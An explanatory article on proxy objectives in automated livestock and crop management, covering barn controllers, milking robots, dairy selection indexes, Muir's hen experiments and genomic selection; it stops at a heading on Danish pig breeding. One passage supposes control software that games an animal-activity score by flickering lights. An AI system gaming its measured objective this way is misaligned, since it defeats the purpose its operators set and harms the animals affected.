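# Proxy objectives in automated livestock and crop management

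## What farm software optimises and what a proxy objective is

Farmers use software to make, or help make, decisions they once made by eye and from experience, such as which animals to breed from, what to feed them, how warm to keep a barn, when to milk a cow, and how much fertiliser or water to put on a field. Precision livestock farming means managing animals with sensors and software that monitor them continuously. Precision agriculture is a wider term that also covers crops. Dawkins (2021), in *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?*, describes such systems as sensors joined to control mechanisms that make management decisions "either with or without human intervention".

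Most automated farm management systems are built to make some quantity, called the objective function, as large or as small as possible. This quantity is usually easy to get from a scale, a meter or an invoice, such as weight gained, litres of milk or the cost of a tonne of feed. People also want healthy animals, drinkable water downstream, soil that will still grow a crop in thirty years, and a farmer who makes a living. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people want.

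### Six kinds of system

| System | What it measures | What it decides | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic evaluation | Performance records and DNA of animals and their relatives | Which animals rank highest as parents | A selection index: a weighted sum of each animal's estimated genetic merit for several traits |
| Feed formulation | Ingredient prices and nutrient contents | The recipe for a feed | Lowest cost per tonne that still meets the nutrient requirements |
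| Barn control | Temperature, humidity, gases, sometimes feed intake and body weight | Fans, heaters, lights, sometimes feed | Closeness to a target temperature or growth curve |
| Milking robots | Each cow's identity, milk yield and time since her last milking | Whether to milk her now and how much extra feed she gets | Usually milk per cow or milk per robot |
| Fertiliser and irrigation advice | Soil tests, soil moisture, weather, images of the crop | How much nitrogen or water to apply, and when | Expected yield, or crop value minus input cost |
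| Greenhouse control | Temperature, humidity, light, carbon dioxide | Heating, vents, lamps, carbon dioxide dosing | Crop growth, or crop value minus energy cost |

The last column simplifies a little. A feed program optimises in the strict mathematical sense, searching all the recipes that meet the requirements and returning the cheapest. A milking robot mostly follows rules, such as letting a cow enter if six hours have passed since her last milking. The optimising happened earlier, when a manufacturer or an adviser chose six hours because it gave more milk than four or ten. Both systems have a proxy objective, but the robot's is built into a setting that looks like a technical default.

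### A barn in winter

In a hypothetical barn with 1,000 pigs, the temperature is 17°C and the target is 19°C, so a controller slows the fans to let less warm air escape. A minute later, it checks the temperature and adjusts the fans again. This is closed-loop control, which means measuring a result, comparing it with a target and adjusting the inputs automatically. At this stage, the farmer has chosen the target and the controller only maintains it.

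Now the farmer buys software that chooses the ventilation rate itself. It needs a criterion, and the farmer picks the feed conversion ratio, which is the kilograms of feed used per kilogram of weight gained. Feed is the largest cost in raising pigs, so a lower ratio usually means more money. Over the fattening period the pigs eat 243,000 kg and gain 90,000 kg:

feed conversion ratio = 243,000 / 90,000 = 2.7

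That ratio is the objective function. Cold pigs burn feed to stay warm, and fans blow heat out of the building, so the software slows the fans further. The pigs gain the same 90,000 kg on 234,000 kg of feed, and the ratio drops to 2.6. But slower fans also remove less ammonia, a gas from manure that irritates eyes and lungs. The ammonia build-up is a side effect, a change in something the objective does not include.

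The farmer can respond with a constraint, a limit the system must respect whatever it costs the objective. Write *v* for the ventilation rate, *F* for feed used, *G* for weight gained and *A* for the ammonia level in parts per million. The software then solves:

minimise *F*(*v*) / *G*(*v*), subject to *A*(*v*) ≤ 20

As long as less ventilation improves the ratio, the best solution is exactly at the ammonia limit of 20 parts per million. Nothing in the formula makes 8 better than 20, even if the pigs' lungs would be healthier at 8. The constraint protects the pigs only from ammonia above the chosen limit, and only while the sensor works.

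The ratio indirectly reflects some of what the farmer cares about. If the farm counts only the weight of pigs it sells, a pig that dies at 60 kg has eaten feed without adding to that weight, so deaths make the ratio worse. A pig that coughs all winter but still grows well does not. Production measures typically reflect welfare problems only when they slow growth or kill the animal.

### Software, managers and regulators

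Three different numbers can easily be optimised on a single dairy farm, each by a different party, and these goals may conflict. The common statement that "the farm" or "the system" optimises milk, growth or cost doesn't identify who is doing the optimising.

Goldsmith's *Introduction to the Understanding Automatic Milking Systems Article Series* explains that a milking robot uses robotic arms, sensors and automated controls to milk cows with very little human involvement. Suppose the robot's software is set to favour milk per cow, and so admits each cow about three times a day.

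An owner, lender or consultant may pay or compare managers by a separate indicator. In Australia, the New South Wales agriculture department (NSW DPIRD) reported in *Automated Milking Systems delivers comparable performance to conventional systems* that, for most pasture-based farms with robots, the key to better profit was more cows per robot, not more frequent milking of each cow. In a hypothetical example, a robot that can do 150 milkings a day can serve 50 cows three times each or 75 cows twice each. A manager whose bonus depends on cows per robot will buy more cows and change the robot's settings to match, and the software will carry out the new settings just as it did the old ones.

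Regulators enforce a third figure, a limit on the somatic cell count in a farm's bulk milk tank. Somatic cells in milk are mostly white blood cells, and their number rises when an udder is infected. According to the Merck Veterinary Manual, the federal limit in February 2026 was 750,000 cells per millilitre in the United States and 400,000 in Canada, and the EU also sets 400,000, calculated as a geometric mean. Recent estimates put the average count in both North American countries at 179,000, though the two averages were calculated differently. A typical herd is therefore well below the legal limit, which changes behaviour mainly on farms close to it. Because milk from healthy cows dilutes milk from sick ones in the tank, a herd can also meet the limit while several of its cows have infected udders.

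The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because it affects who can fix the problem. A programmer can rewrite the robot's rules without changing the manager's bonus. Responsibility is spread more widely in breeding, where a breeding organisation chooses the weights in the selection index, software computes the ranking, and thousands of farmers decide whose semen to buy.

### Omission, bad measurement and gaming

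Proxy objectives fail in more than one way, and people tend to run the ways together under the heading of "bad metrics".

The simplest way a proxy objective fails is by omission. Something people value is missing from both the objective and the constraints, so the system sacrifices it whenever that improves the objective. In a hypothetical case, a fertiliser program picks the nitrogen rate with the highest expected profit per hectare but has no term for nitrate that washes into the village well. The farm earns more and the well water gets worse, even though every figure in the program is correct.

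Bad measurement occurs when someone tries to include the valued thing, but the number used tracks it poorly. Suppose a dairy uses leg sensors to score cow comfort by the hours each cow spends lying down. Cows with sore feet also lie down for longer, so the lamest pen gets the best comfort score. Real sensors have the same problem. Dawkins cites work in which cows' eye temperature fell both when handlers confined them for foot trimming and when they got very tasty food. *Ethical concerns of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications in livestock farming* (Baxter, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 5% of commercially available pig sensor systems had external validation.

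Metric gaming means improving the reported number without improving what it is meant to measure. In a hypothetical case, a pork company ranks its barn managers by the share of pigs that die in their barns. One manager moves up the ranking by selling the weakest pigs to a dealer a week before they would have died, although just as many pigs die as before.

Gaming differs from bad measurement because it requires a person or program that responds to the measure. The leg sensor gives wrong readings even if nobody acts on them, whereas the mortality figure was a fair measure until promotions depended on it. Gaming can also happen without dishonesty. If software adjusts a barn to raise an activity score from a camera, and flickering lights make the birds move more, the software may settle on flickering lights even though no one meant to cheat.

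These problems also need different fixes. A better sensor would not protect the village well, because the fertiliser program's objective has no term that uses the reading. The pig manager's objective already includes a term for deaths, so adding one would not stop the manager from using the dealer to get around it.

Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it is a target, underlies both gaming and much bad measurement. Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* traces it to "Problems of Monetary Management", a speech that the British economist Charles Goodhart gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Goodhart was discussing monetary targets, which governments use to try to steer an economy by controlling how much money circulates. He remarked that a pattern seen in past statistics is liable to break down once somebody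 uses it "for control purposes", and later described this as a throwaway remark. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the shorter version about measures and targets in the 1990s.

In an ordinary herd, fast-growing pigs are mostly the healthy ones because illness slows growth, so a vet could reasonably use daily weight gain as a rough sign of health. But if a company starts to raise weight gain directly, with richer feed and faster-growing breeds, gain might rise in all the pigs, including those whose legs cannot carry the extra weight. Weight gain would then be a less reliable sign of health, because the link between the two depended on the old way of farming.

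The law describes a tendency, and some targets remain good measures when the only easy way to raise them is to improve what they measure. The law also doesn't explain omission very well. The fertiliser program left out the village's water, but nobody had used its profit figure to measure the water, so no measure had become unreliable. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into several mechanisms.

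### How many farms use these systems

The share of farms using precision agriculture depends heavily on what one counts. Every two years, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) asks farmers whether they used it in the past twelve months. Its examples include satellite guidance, variable-rate spreading, electronic tags, precision feeding and robotic milking. USDA's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) reports that 22% of farms had used it, down from 27% in 2023. The share ranged from 4% in West Virginia to 50% in North Dakota. RFD-TV's *Southern Farmers Expand Online Buying, Reassess Precision Ag Tools* links the decline to tighter margins, which is plausible, but USDA did not ask farmers for their reasons.

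The percentage of farms that use the software understates its reach, because the department counts any place that sells at least $1,000 of produce a year as a farm. In the EU, about 18% of farms with agricultural land used some form of precision farming in 2023, but those farms managed about 44% of the land, according to Eurostat data in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among weakest EU states for farm digitalisation* (2026). About 11% of farms used a farm management information system and about 7% used robotics.

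Reported adoption is far higher when survey questions are looser. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed 1,444 farms in nine EU countries in 2024 for *The state of digitalisation in EU agriculture* (2025). According to Red PAC's *The report on the digitalization of agriculture in Europe reveals inequalities*, the survey found that 79% had adopted some digital technology for crops and 83% used at least one digital tool for livestock. Simple tools such as phone apps and digital records account for much of this, and milking robots remained marginal.

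Automation has gone furthest in dairying, but very unevenly. In Denmark, 707 of the 1,762 herds in the national milk-recording scheme had milking robots on 15 July 2026, or 40% of the herds and 34% of the cows, according to SEGES's *Mælkekvalitet og antal AMS i Danmark* (2026). In the United States, only 6% of milk came from cows milked by free-standing "box" robots in 2021, the latest year covered by *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026). Partly automated equipment, such as computerised feed delivery, was used in producing about half of US milk. Records, diets and breeding reach far more animals than robots do, and at least 90% of US milk came from farms that used individual cow records, diets designed by a nutritionist, or reproductive technology such as sexed semen. Genetic testing is still spreading. The number of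 genomically tested dairy females in Australia rose by 14%, according to DairyNews.today's *DataGene*, which draws on the 2025–26 annual report of the country's genetic evaluation body.

Farmers have adopted general-purpose AI faster than any of the hardware. McKinsey surveyed 5,500 farmers in ten countries between April and June 2026 and found that 17% used generative AI for farm tasks, while very few used robotics (Claims Journal, *Farmers Are Embracing AI More Than Any Other Tech, McKinsey Says*, 2026).

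### Which systems act without approval

Barn controllers, greenhouse controllers and milking robots act on their own from minute to minute, while a person sets the targets in advance and deals with alarms. Genetic evaluation and feed formulation programs usually just produce a ranking or a recipe, which a breeder or nutritionist accepts or changes. Crop systems fall in between. A farmer may approve a fertiliser map, and the spreader then varies the dose across the field without further approval. Irrigation products range from sending a message to a phone to opening valves automatically when the soil dries past a threshold.

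Official statistics only roughly separate farms where software acts alone from farms where it only provides information. The American survey question puts milking robots and yield maps in one category, so its 22% includes both kinds of farm. Statistics Poland lists robots separately, as "fully mechanized, autonomous machines", but counts variable-rate spreading and precision irrigation under another heading, although a variable-rate spreader also adjusts its dose automatically.

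Human approval is a limited safeguard, because a nutritionist who sees only prices and nutrient levels will approve a recipe on the same grounds that the program chose it. Still, a person can notice a cough or a smell in the barn that no sensor records. Researchers are working to let software make more of these decisions on its own. The European Federation of Animal Science (EAAP) has announced a session on autonomous decision making for its June 2027 conference on AI, and the session text describes the move from passive data collection to "active, autonomous management" as the next frontier. Most European farms are far from this. In the Joint Research Centre's survey, farmers still collected most of their data by hand or with basic digital tools.

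## Breeding indexes and the traits they leave out

Farmers and breeding companies tend to buy from the top of breeding software's list, so whoever writes the ranking formula strongly influences the next generation. Mistakes in the formula are slow to correct. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, estimate that a change in a breeding programme can take five to ten years to produce a real change in the animals on commercial farms.

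### From farm records to the next generation

In dairy cattle the routine has five steps:

1. Farmers and milk-recording services write down how much milk, fat and protein each cow gives, when she becomes pregnant, which illnesses she has and when she leaves the herd. Laboratories read the DNA of many animals.
2. Software turns these records into a breeding value for each trait, the animal's estimated genetic merit as a parent. It compares relatives across many herds to separate good genes from good feeding. A bull gives no milk, so his figure for milk comes from his daughters, other relatives and his DNA.
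3. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the selection index.
4. Breeding companies collect semen from high-ranking bulls, and farmers choose among them.
5. The daughters grow up and start to milk, and their records go back into step 1.

Written out, the index *I* for one animal is:

*I* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the animal's estimated merit for the first trait, *a*₁ is the weight on that trait, and so on for all *n* traits. Net Merit, the US government's dairy index, weights each trait by its value in dollars of lifetime profit. Its merit estimates are half of the breeding values because a parent passes on half of its genes. USDA (2025) gives figures for an example Holstein bull under the 2025 revision of the index, and multiplying each estimate by its weight shows how much each trait contributes to his score.

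| Trait | Bull's figure | Dollars per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | +114 lb | 5.01 | $571 |
| Protein | +70 lb | 3.33 | $233 |
| Productive life (time in the herd) | +5.1 months | 30 | $153 |
| Body weight score | −1.49 | −57 | $85 |
| Milk volume | +2,073 lb | 0.022 | $46 |
| Cow survival | +0.9 points | 14.3 | $13 |
| Six diseases, combined | +$11 | 1 | $11 |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | −0.1 points | 6 | −$1 |
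| Nine other terms | | | $60 |
| **Net Merit** | | | **$1,171** |

The bull's average daughter should earn $1,171 more over her life than a typical Holstein born in 2020, and nearly half of that comes from butterfat. If his daughters' pregnancy rate were two points lower and nothing else changed, his index value would fall by $12 and his ranking would barely change. Fertility matters somewhat more than this suggests, because farmers often cull cows that fail to get pregnant, and the index counts that loss under productive life.

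### How a trait outside the index changes

Suppose breeders select on milk yield alone. Fertility can still change, because some genes affect both traits, and because genes that sit close together on a chromosome tend to pass to the calf together. The genetic correlation measures the net result. Rauw and colleagues give the standard formula for the correlated response, which is the change per generation in an unselected trait Y when breeders select on trait X:

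CR = *i* · *h*_X · *h*_Y · *r*_g · σ_PY

- *i* is the selection intensity: how far the chosen parents stand above the average candidate in trait X, measured in standard deviations.
- *h*_X is the square root of the heritability of X. Heritability is the share of the differences among animals that comes from their genes.
- *h*_Y is the square root of the heritability of Y.
- *r*_g is the genetic correlation between X and Y, from −1 to 1.
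- σ_PY is the standard deviation of Y as measured in the animals themselves, which shows how widely they differ.

As an illustration, let X be milk yield and Y a fertility score with a standard deviation of 20 points. Take *i* = 1, *h*_X = 0.55, *h*_Y = 0.2 and *r*_g = −0.4:

CR = 1 × 0.55 × 0.2 × (−0.4) × 20 = −0.88

Fertility falls by 0.88 points a generation, although nobody selected against it. It would not change if the genetic correlation were zero, and it would rise by 0.88 points a generation if the correlation were +0.4.

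A fall of 0.88 is less than a twentieth of the standard deviation, and no farmer would notice it among the differences between cows. After ten generations at the same rate, the fall reaches 8.8 points. An *h*_Y of 0.2 also means a heritability of 0.04, so genes explain only 4% of the differences in fertility within the herd. A vet called to a cow that will not conceive would be right to suspect feed, season or staff first, even while the breed's genetic average falls. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch educational site, notes in its breeding textbook that people usually recognise such effects only afterwards, because the change is slow and they get used to it.

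Putting fertility into the index helps only if its weight is large enough. Take the same correlation of −0.4, measure both traits in genetic standard deviations, and assume that the software estimates both equally well. The change in fertility is then proportional to:

(weight on fertility) − 0.4 × (weight on milk)

If an index gives milk a weight of 1 and fertility a weight of 0.1, fertility still falls at a little over three-quarters of the rate seen when selecting for milk alone. It stops falling when its weight reaches 0.4. A breeding organisation can therefore truthfully say that its index includes fertility even if selecting on that index still reduces fertility.

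### Decades of selection for milk

USDA's first index, in 1971, had two terms, milk and fat. USDA added protein later in the decade, and for about the next fifteen years the national index covered only those three traits.

Breeding dairy cows for higher milk yield worked. Oltenacu and Broom (2010), in *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield*, report that average US production per cow rose by 5,997 kg between 1957 and 2007, and that genetics accounts for 3,390 kg (56%) of the increase. Better feeding and management account for the rest, and for most of the gain before the mid-1980s. These genetics also spread abroad, as exports of American Holstein semen grew from about 400,000 units in 1973 to almost 8 million in 1997. The British herd, once mostly Friesian, became about 90% North American Holstein in origin.

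Dairy cows became harder to get pregnant. In 143 US commercial herds, inseminations per pregnancy rose from 2.0 in 1980 to more than 3.5 in 2000, and the interval between calvings grew from under 13 months to over 14.5. In Britain, the share of cows that became pregnant at first insemination fell from 56% in 1975–1982 to about 40% in 1995–1998. Recorded lameness in British dairy cows rose from under 10% per lactation in 1980 to over 20% in 1990.

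Oltenacu and Broom argue that selection for yield largely caused the decline in fertility and health. Their main evidence is a review of 14 genetic studies, which found that genes for higher milk yield also tend to increase disease. The genetic correlation with milk yield ranged from 0.15 to 0.68 for mastitis (an udder infection), 0.24 to 0.48 for lameness, and 0.26 to 0.65 for ketosis (a disorder of cows that burn too much body fat). These figures make it very likely that selection increased disease, but they don't show how much of the observed rise it caused, because housing, feeding and herd size changed over the same years. For lameness, Oltenacu and Broom name the spread of cubicle housing as one of the causes.

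Selection experiments separate genes from management better, since both groups of cows live on the same farm. Rauw and colleagues collected several, and the results are mixed:

- In a 20-year experiment, cows bred for high yield took 217 days after calving to become pregnant again, against 74 days for the controls. But the comparison involved only 20 cows.
- In an experiment with 1,056 Jerseys, the difference was 110 days against 99.
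- An experiment with 625 Holsteins found no significant difference in the trend over the years, although the selected cows gave about 2,200 kg more milk.
- In an experiment with 187 Holsteins, selected cows needed 1.9 inseminations and controls 1.8, which was not a significant difference.

The largest effect comes from the smallest group, which is a reason to discount it. Disease rates followed a similar pattern. In one comparison, 20% of cows with high genetic potential for milk had digestive disorders and 9% had foot rot, compared with 11% and 4% of cows with low potential. However, a separate 23-year experiment found no significant differences in difficult births, retained placentas or udder swelling.

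Records from ordinary farms are more plentiful but harder to interpret. Farmers often wait longer before inseminating a high-yielding cow, give her more chances to conceive and hesitate to cull her, all of which make her look less fertile. They may also give their best cows special treatment, and some owners of elite cows have inflated their records. The evidence supports a genetic contribution to the fall in fertility, but it doesn't support an estimate of the percentage due to genetics, like the one for milk yield.

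Fertility was always valuable to farmers, but the index left it out. Oltenacu and Broom report that adding mastitis resistance and fertility to the British profit index could raise the economic gain from selection by up to 80% compared with selecting on milk production alone. By that estimate, selecting for milk alone was also bad for farmers' finances. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production*, attribute much of the omission to convenience, because breeding programmes selected for traits they already had data on. Growth and yield are easy to record and respond quickly to selection, whereas health and welfare traits are costly to record, and fertility has low heritability.

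### What happened when fertility and health entered the index

Until the mid-1990s, most national breeding programmes selected mainly for production and for body traits such as udder shape. The Scandinavian programmes also selected for functional traits, including resistance to mastitis. They had the data to do this because Nordic countries routinely recorded diseases in their herds.

In Norway, about 15 of every 100 cows received treatment for clinical mastitis in 1975, rising to 44 in 1994 and then falling to 23 in 2002. Oltenacu and Broom take this as evidence that including mastitis resistance in the breeding programme was effective. The fall is large, and because milk yield and mastitis are genetically correlated, a programme that ignored the disease would be expected to increase it. But the national figures have no control group. Better hygiene may have contributed to the fall, and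 because the figures count treatments, they would also change if farmers became more or less willing to call the vet.

The United States added traits to its index in stages. *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (VanRaden, 2004) lists the main additions: productive life and somatic cell score (a measure of udder infection) in 1994, body traits in 2000, and cow fertility and calving ease in 2003. VanRaden expected the 2003 version to bring 2% more progress, worth $5 million a year nationally. The percentages below come from USDA's history of the index. They are grouped by kind of trait and don't show whether the index favours more or less of a trait.

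| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Fertility | Survival and time in herd | Udder health and disease | Body size and feed use | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1994 | 74 | 0 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 35 | 11 | 22 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 2021 | 39 | 7 | 20 | 5 | 21 | 8 |
| 2025 | 39 | 6 | 19 | 5 | 25 | 6 |

Fertility's share of the index peaked in 2010 and has nearly halved since, partly because the shares must add up to 100% and body size and feed use now take up a quarter. The 2025 revision also shifted emphasis from protein to butterfat, following prices, and recalculated the value of fertility to reflect newer ways of managing reproduction. The revision barely changed the ranking of young Holstein bulls, whose scores on the 2021 and 2025 versions have a correlation of 0.992.

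USDA also projects that a decade of selection on the 2025 index will raise breeding values by about 137 lb for fat and 7.7 months for productive life. Resistance to mastitis should improve by 1.9 percentage points and cows' conception rate by 2.2. Daughter pregnancy rate should fall by 0.2 points, even though the index gives it a positive weight. One point is worth about four days, so the loss is less than a day, and fertility overall should at least hold steady. The grazing version of the index gives fertility more weight, because herds on pasture need cows to calve in season, and this makes the correlation between pregnancy rate and the index slightly positive.

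These are forecasts of genetic change, and farms' actual results also depend on management. USDA assumes an average of 2.38 inseminations per lactation for cows, well below the average of more than 3.5 in those 143 herds in 2000. The figures cover different herds, and many farms now use hormone programmes to time ovulation, so better genes can account for only part of the improvement, if any. Those programmes have also made pregnancy rate a poorer measure of fertility, since a cow may become pregnant later because her owner chose to wait. USDA responded by moving some of pregnancy rate's value to conception rate.

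Net Merit has no separate term for lameness. Its health component covers mastitis, ketosis, milk fever, displaced stomach and two disorders of the womb after calving. The closest trait is a score for the shape of feet and legs, which gets 0.4% of the emphasis, and USDA expects selection on the index to lower that score slightly. Farmers cull many lame cows, so the productive life trait captures part of the problem, but the index barely accounts for lame cows that stay in the herd.

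The way Net Merit prices disease also limits what it can protect. The 2025 revision puts the cost of a case of mastitis at $98, which covers treatment, labour, discarded milk and some lost yield, but not the cow's pain. USDA notes that society may care about animal welfare but that Net Merit puts no price on it. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which publishes the US evaluations, similarly states in *Lifetime Merit Indexes* that including a trait raises profitability when the trait has both economic value and genetic variation. Under that rule, an index includes health to the extent that illness costs the farmer money.

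### Resource allocation theory

Genetic correlations show a conflict between milk production and health, but not its cause. One explanation is resource allocation theory, which the geneticist Rolf Beilharz and colleagues developed from the 1970s onwards. An animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, so whatever it uses to produce milk is unavailable for reproduction, movement or fighting infection.

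In the theory, an animal divides a fixed total of resources among components of fitness that multiply together. Suppose it has 10 units to divide between number of litters and litter size, and each unit buys one litter or one more offspring per litter. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25 young, while raising litter size to 8 leaves enough for only 2 litters, or 16 young. Natural selection would favour middling values of both. A breeder who selects only for litter size pushes the animal away from that balance, as Danish pig breeders found in a more complicated form.

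Better feeding can hide the conflict for a while. With 14 units, the same animal could have 6 litters of 8, increasing both the number of litters and their size. Rauw and colleagues credit this idea to the geneticist J. M. Rendel, who suggested in 1963 that two traits increase together when resources are plentiful and compete when they are scarce.

Dairy cows fit the theory fairly well. Selection for yield also raises appetite, but not enough to support the extra milk, because the genetic correlation between yield and feed intake is only about 0.46 to 0.65. In early lactation, high-yielding cows therefore burn body fat and sometimes muscle. In one comparison, cows that gave more than 12,000 kg of milk lost 0.64 points of body condition on a five-point scale, against 0.38 for cows that gave less than 6,000 kg. Also consistent with the theory, data from before 1970 show little or no association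 between yield and poor fertility, and studies began to report one more often after 1975, as yields climbed. High-yielding Western breeds also struggle to stay healthy and fertile in the tropics, where feed is limited and coping with heat and disease uses the same resources.

But the theory is too flexible, because it can attribute a decline in health after selection to short resources and the absence of a decline to sufficient ones. Testing it requires an independent measure of the animal's total resources, and Rauw and colleagues themselves asked for research on the quantities involved. Some evidence conflicts with the theory. In the studies they reviewed, the genetic correlation between milk yield and displaced stomach was close to zero or slightly negative, although displaced stomach is a typical disease of early lactation. The theory also does little to explain harms that are mainly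 mechanical, like the strain of a fast-growing chicken's weight on its legs.

The newest part of Net Merit is based on residual feed intake, the difference between what a cow eats and what her size and production would predict. Since 2021 the index has rewarded cows that eat less than predicted, and in 2025 this accounts for 14% of its relative value. USDA treats the extra feed as a cost. Rauw and colleagues discuss the same quantity as a possible measure of what an animal has left for movement, stress and disease, and they warn that gains in feed efficiency may come partly from reducing that reserve. USDA's feed records come from more than 8,000 research cows, most of them on diets comparable to those of successful commercial herds, and a smaller reserve might go unnoticed under those conditions. The index's health terms would work against any harm, but only for the diseases that farms record.

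### Muir's hens

In laying hens, much of the harm comes from other birds, whereas in dairy cows milk production competes with the cow's own health. Hens in a shared cage may peck each other's feathers and sometimes kill and eat one another, so egg producers commonly trim their beaks. An aggressive hen can have an excellent egg record while the hens around her stop laying or die.

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, set out the mathematics. Each hen has a direct breeding value *A*_D, the effect of her genes on her own performance, and a social breeding value *A*_S, their effect on each cage mate. In a cage of *n* hens, what her genes contribute in total is:

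total breeding value = *A*_D + (*n* − 1) · *A*_S

In a hypothetical cage of twelve, one hen's genes raise her own count by 20 eggs but lower each of her eleven cage mates' counts by 3, for a net effect of 20 − 33 = −13. A gentler hen's genes raise her own count by 5 and each cage mate's by 1, for a net effect of 5 + 11 = 16. A breeder who selects on individual egg counts picks the first hen. When direct and social effects conflict strongly enough and cage mates are unrelated, this kind of selection can worsen the selected trait across the whole population.

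The geneticist William Muir selected hens by family rather than individually. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes his experiment, which began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. He housed each father's daughters together in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on the group's performance, so a hen that harmed her cage mates lowered her own family's record. He also kept an unselected control line, with one bird to a cage.

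| Generation | Group-selected hens that died within a year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | Most of the improvement in survival complete |
| 6 | 8.8% |

In generation 6, the death rate in the shared cages was about the same as among control hens living alone (9.1%). Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because hens lived longer. Surviving hens also laid more often, and egg weight did not change. The speed of the improvement surprised Muir.

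In a second experiment, reported in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) compared three stocks of hens with intact beaks: Muir's selected line, the unselected control line and a commercial strain. They kept hens of each stock both alone and in cages of twelve. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, explain that the commercial birds were a later sample of the line from which Muir's selection experiment had started. In the meantime, its breeder had selected for egg production in single cages.

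Egg production in individual cages was a misleading proxy for egg production in shared cages. The commercial hens laid best when caged alone, but in cages of twelve, 89% of them had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 20% of the group-selected hens. The group-selected hens laid the most eggs in the shared cages.

The commercial strain in Muir's study came from a separate breeding history, though people often describe the study as if Muir had bred both lines, one from the best individuals and the other from the best families. The commercial hens lived alone during selection, so none of them could have gained eggs by bullying a neighbour. The comparison shows that selection in isolation can produce birds that do very badly together, but not exactly how. The death rates come from deliberately harsh conditions, with full light and untrimmed beaks, so they are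 not the rates on commercial farms.

In a cleaner test, Muir and colleagues selected two lines of Japanese quail for body weight at 43 days, using the same statistical methods in both and keeping sixteen birds to a cage. Cage mates were relatives in one line and a random mix in the other. The researchers report that the line in family cages gained roughly ten times as much from selection as the other, whose gain was not distinguishable from zero. Deaths from fighting and cannibalism were 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. The breeders chose individuals in both lines, so the difference came from whether cage mates were related.

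Group selection raises inbreeding because it keeps or drops whole families, and breeders cannot easily tell which hen in a shared cage laid which egg. Breeders can instead watch the birds and select against pecking directly, and one such programme reduced pecking within three generations. Ellen and colleagues consider this method too laborious for commercial use, and it also misses genetic differences in how likely a hen is to become a victim.

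Muir and colleagues suggest that gentler hens might allow farms to use brighter light, bigger groups and higher stocking densities. Brighter light and untrimmed beaks would benefit the hens, but a manager who optimises eggs per building could use much of the improvement to crowd in more birds.

### Genomic selection

From around 2010, breeders began to rank young animals by their DNA, a method called genomic selection. Software analyzes animals with both DNA and performance records to estimate how each trait relates to many thousands of markers across the genome. It can then estimate the breeding value of a newborn calf that has no performance records, so a breeding company no longer has to wait years for a bull's daughters to produce milk.

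The yearly response to selection on a trait is:

response per year = *i* · ρ · σ_A / *L*

The accuracy ρ is the correlation between estimated and true breeding values, σ_A is the genetic standard deviation of the trait, and *L* is the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born. Genomic selection can raise ρ for young animals and shorten *L*, which speeds up correlated responses as well as the intended gain. In the earlier illustration, fertility fell by 0.88 points a generation. That is 0.18 points a year with a generation interval of five years, and 0.35 with an interval of two and a half years, even if accuracy stays the same. In 1998, Rauw and colleagues warned that DNA technology would speed up harmful side effects along with production.

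Breeders choose which traits to improve with genomic selection. It is especially useful for traits that are expensive to measure or have low heritability, because a breeder can record them in a limited group of animals and predict them in the rest. Muir and colleagues list pecking, bone strength and disease resistance among the candidates. According to the Dutch textbook, genomic selection has made it easier to improve milk production and fertility together.

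Breeding tends to make more progress on traits with more records. In the 2025 Net Merit index, residual feed intake has 14.2% of the relative value, which measures its potential contribution to profit. It has only 6.8% of the actual emphasis in ranking young bulls, because few cows have feed records and the estimates are uncertain. Fat, by contrast, has 24.7% of the value and 31.8% of the emphasis. This is statistically sound, because a breeder should trust a good estimate more than a poor one, but it means that a trait with few records improves slowly even when the index gives it a fair weight.

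Selecting animals by index also leads to inbreeding. Artificial insemination lets one bull father thousands of calves, and if many farmers follow the same index, they choose closely related bulls. Van Marle-Köster and Visser link the overuse of popular sires to the spread of inherited defects in cattle, including an immune deficiency and a fatal malformation of the spine. They also link inbreeding to lower fertility, so selection can reduce fertility even when the selected traits have no unfavourable genetic correlation with it.

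Genomic selection can both reduce and worsen the problems of inbreeding. DNA tests can show which of two full brothers inherited the better genes, so a breeder relies less on favouring whole families. They also reveal carriers of known defects, which US and Australian breeders could use to avoid mating two carriers. But shorter generations allow inbreeding to build up faster per year, and a few bulls with outstanding scores can spread their genes through the population before they have any milking daughters.

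Net Merit has no term for inbreeding. USDA recommends separate mating software that takes pedigrees into account, but notes that gains from choosing good matings, unlike gains from selection, do not accumulate across generations. Avoiding a mating between cousins protects one calf but does little to keep rare family lines in the breed. Ellen and colleagues point to a stronger remedy, optimal contribution selection, which restricts how much each parent can contribute to the next generation to keep the rate of inbreeding within a set limit. Keeping to this limit slows short-term progress on the index somewhat.

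## Danish pig breeding and its changing litter targets

Danish pig breeders have changed the litter target in their selection index several times since 2004, mainly because too many piglets were dying. Herd records cover the whole period, so this is an unusually well documented case of breeders correcting a proxy objective.

Most of the selection happens in nucleus herds, which keep purebred pigs. Multiplication herds then produce crossbred sows for production farms, which often mate them with Duroc boars.

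### From total born to LP5

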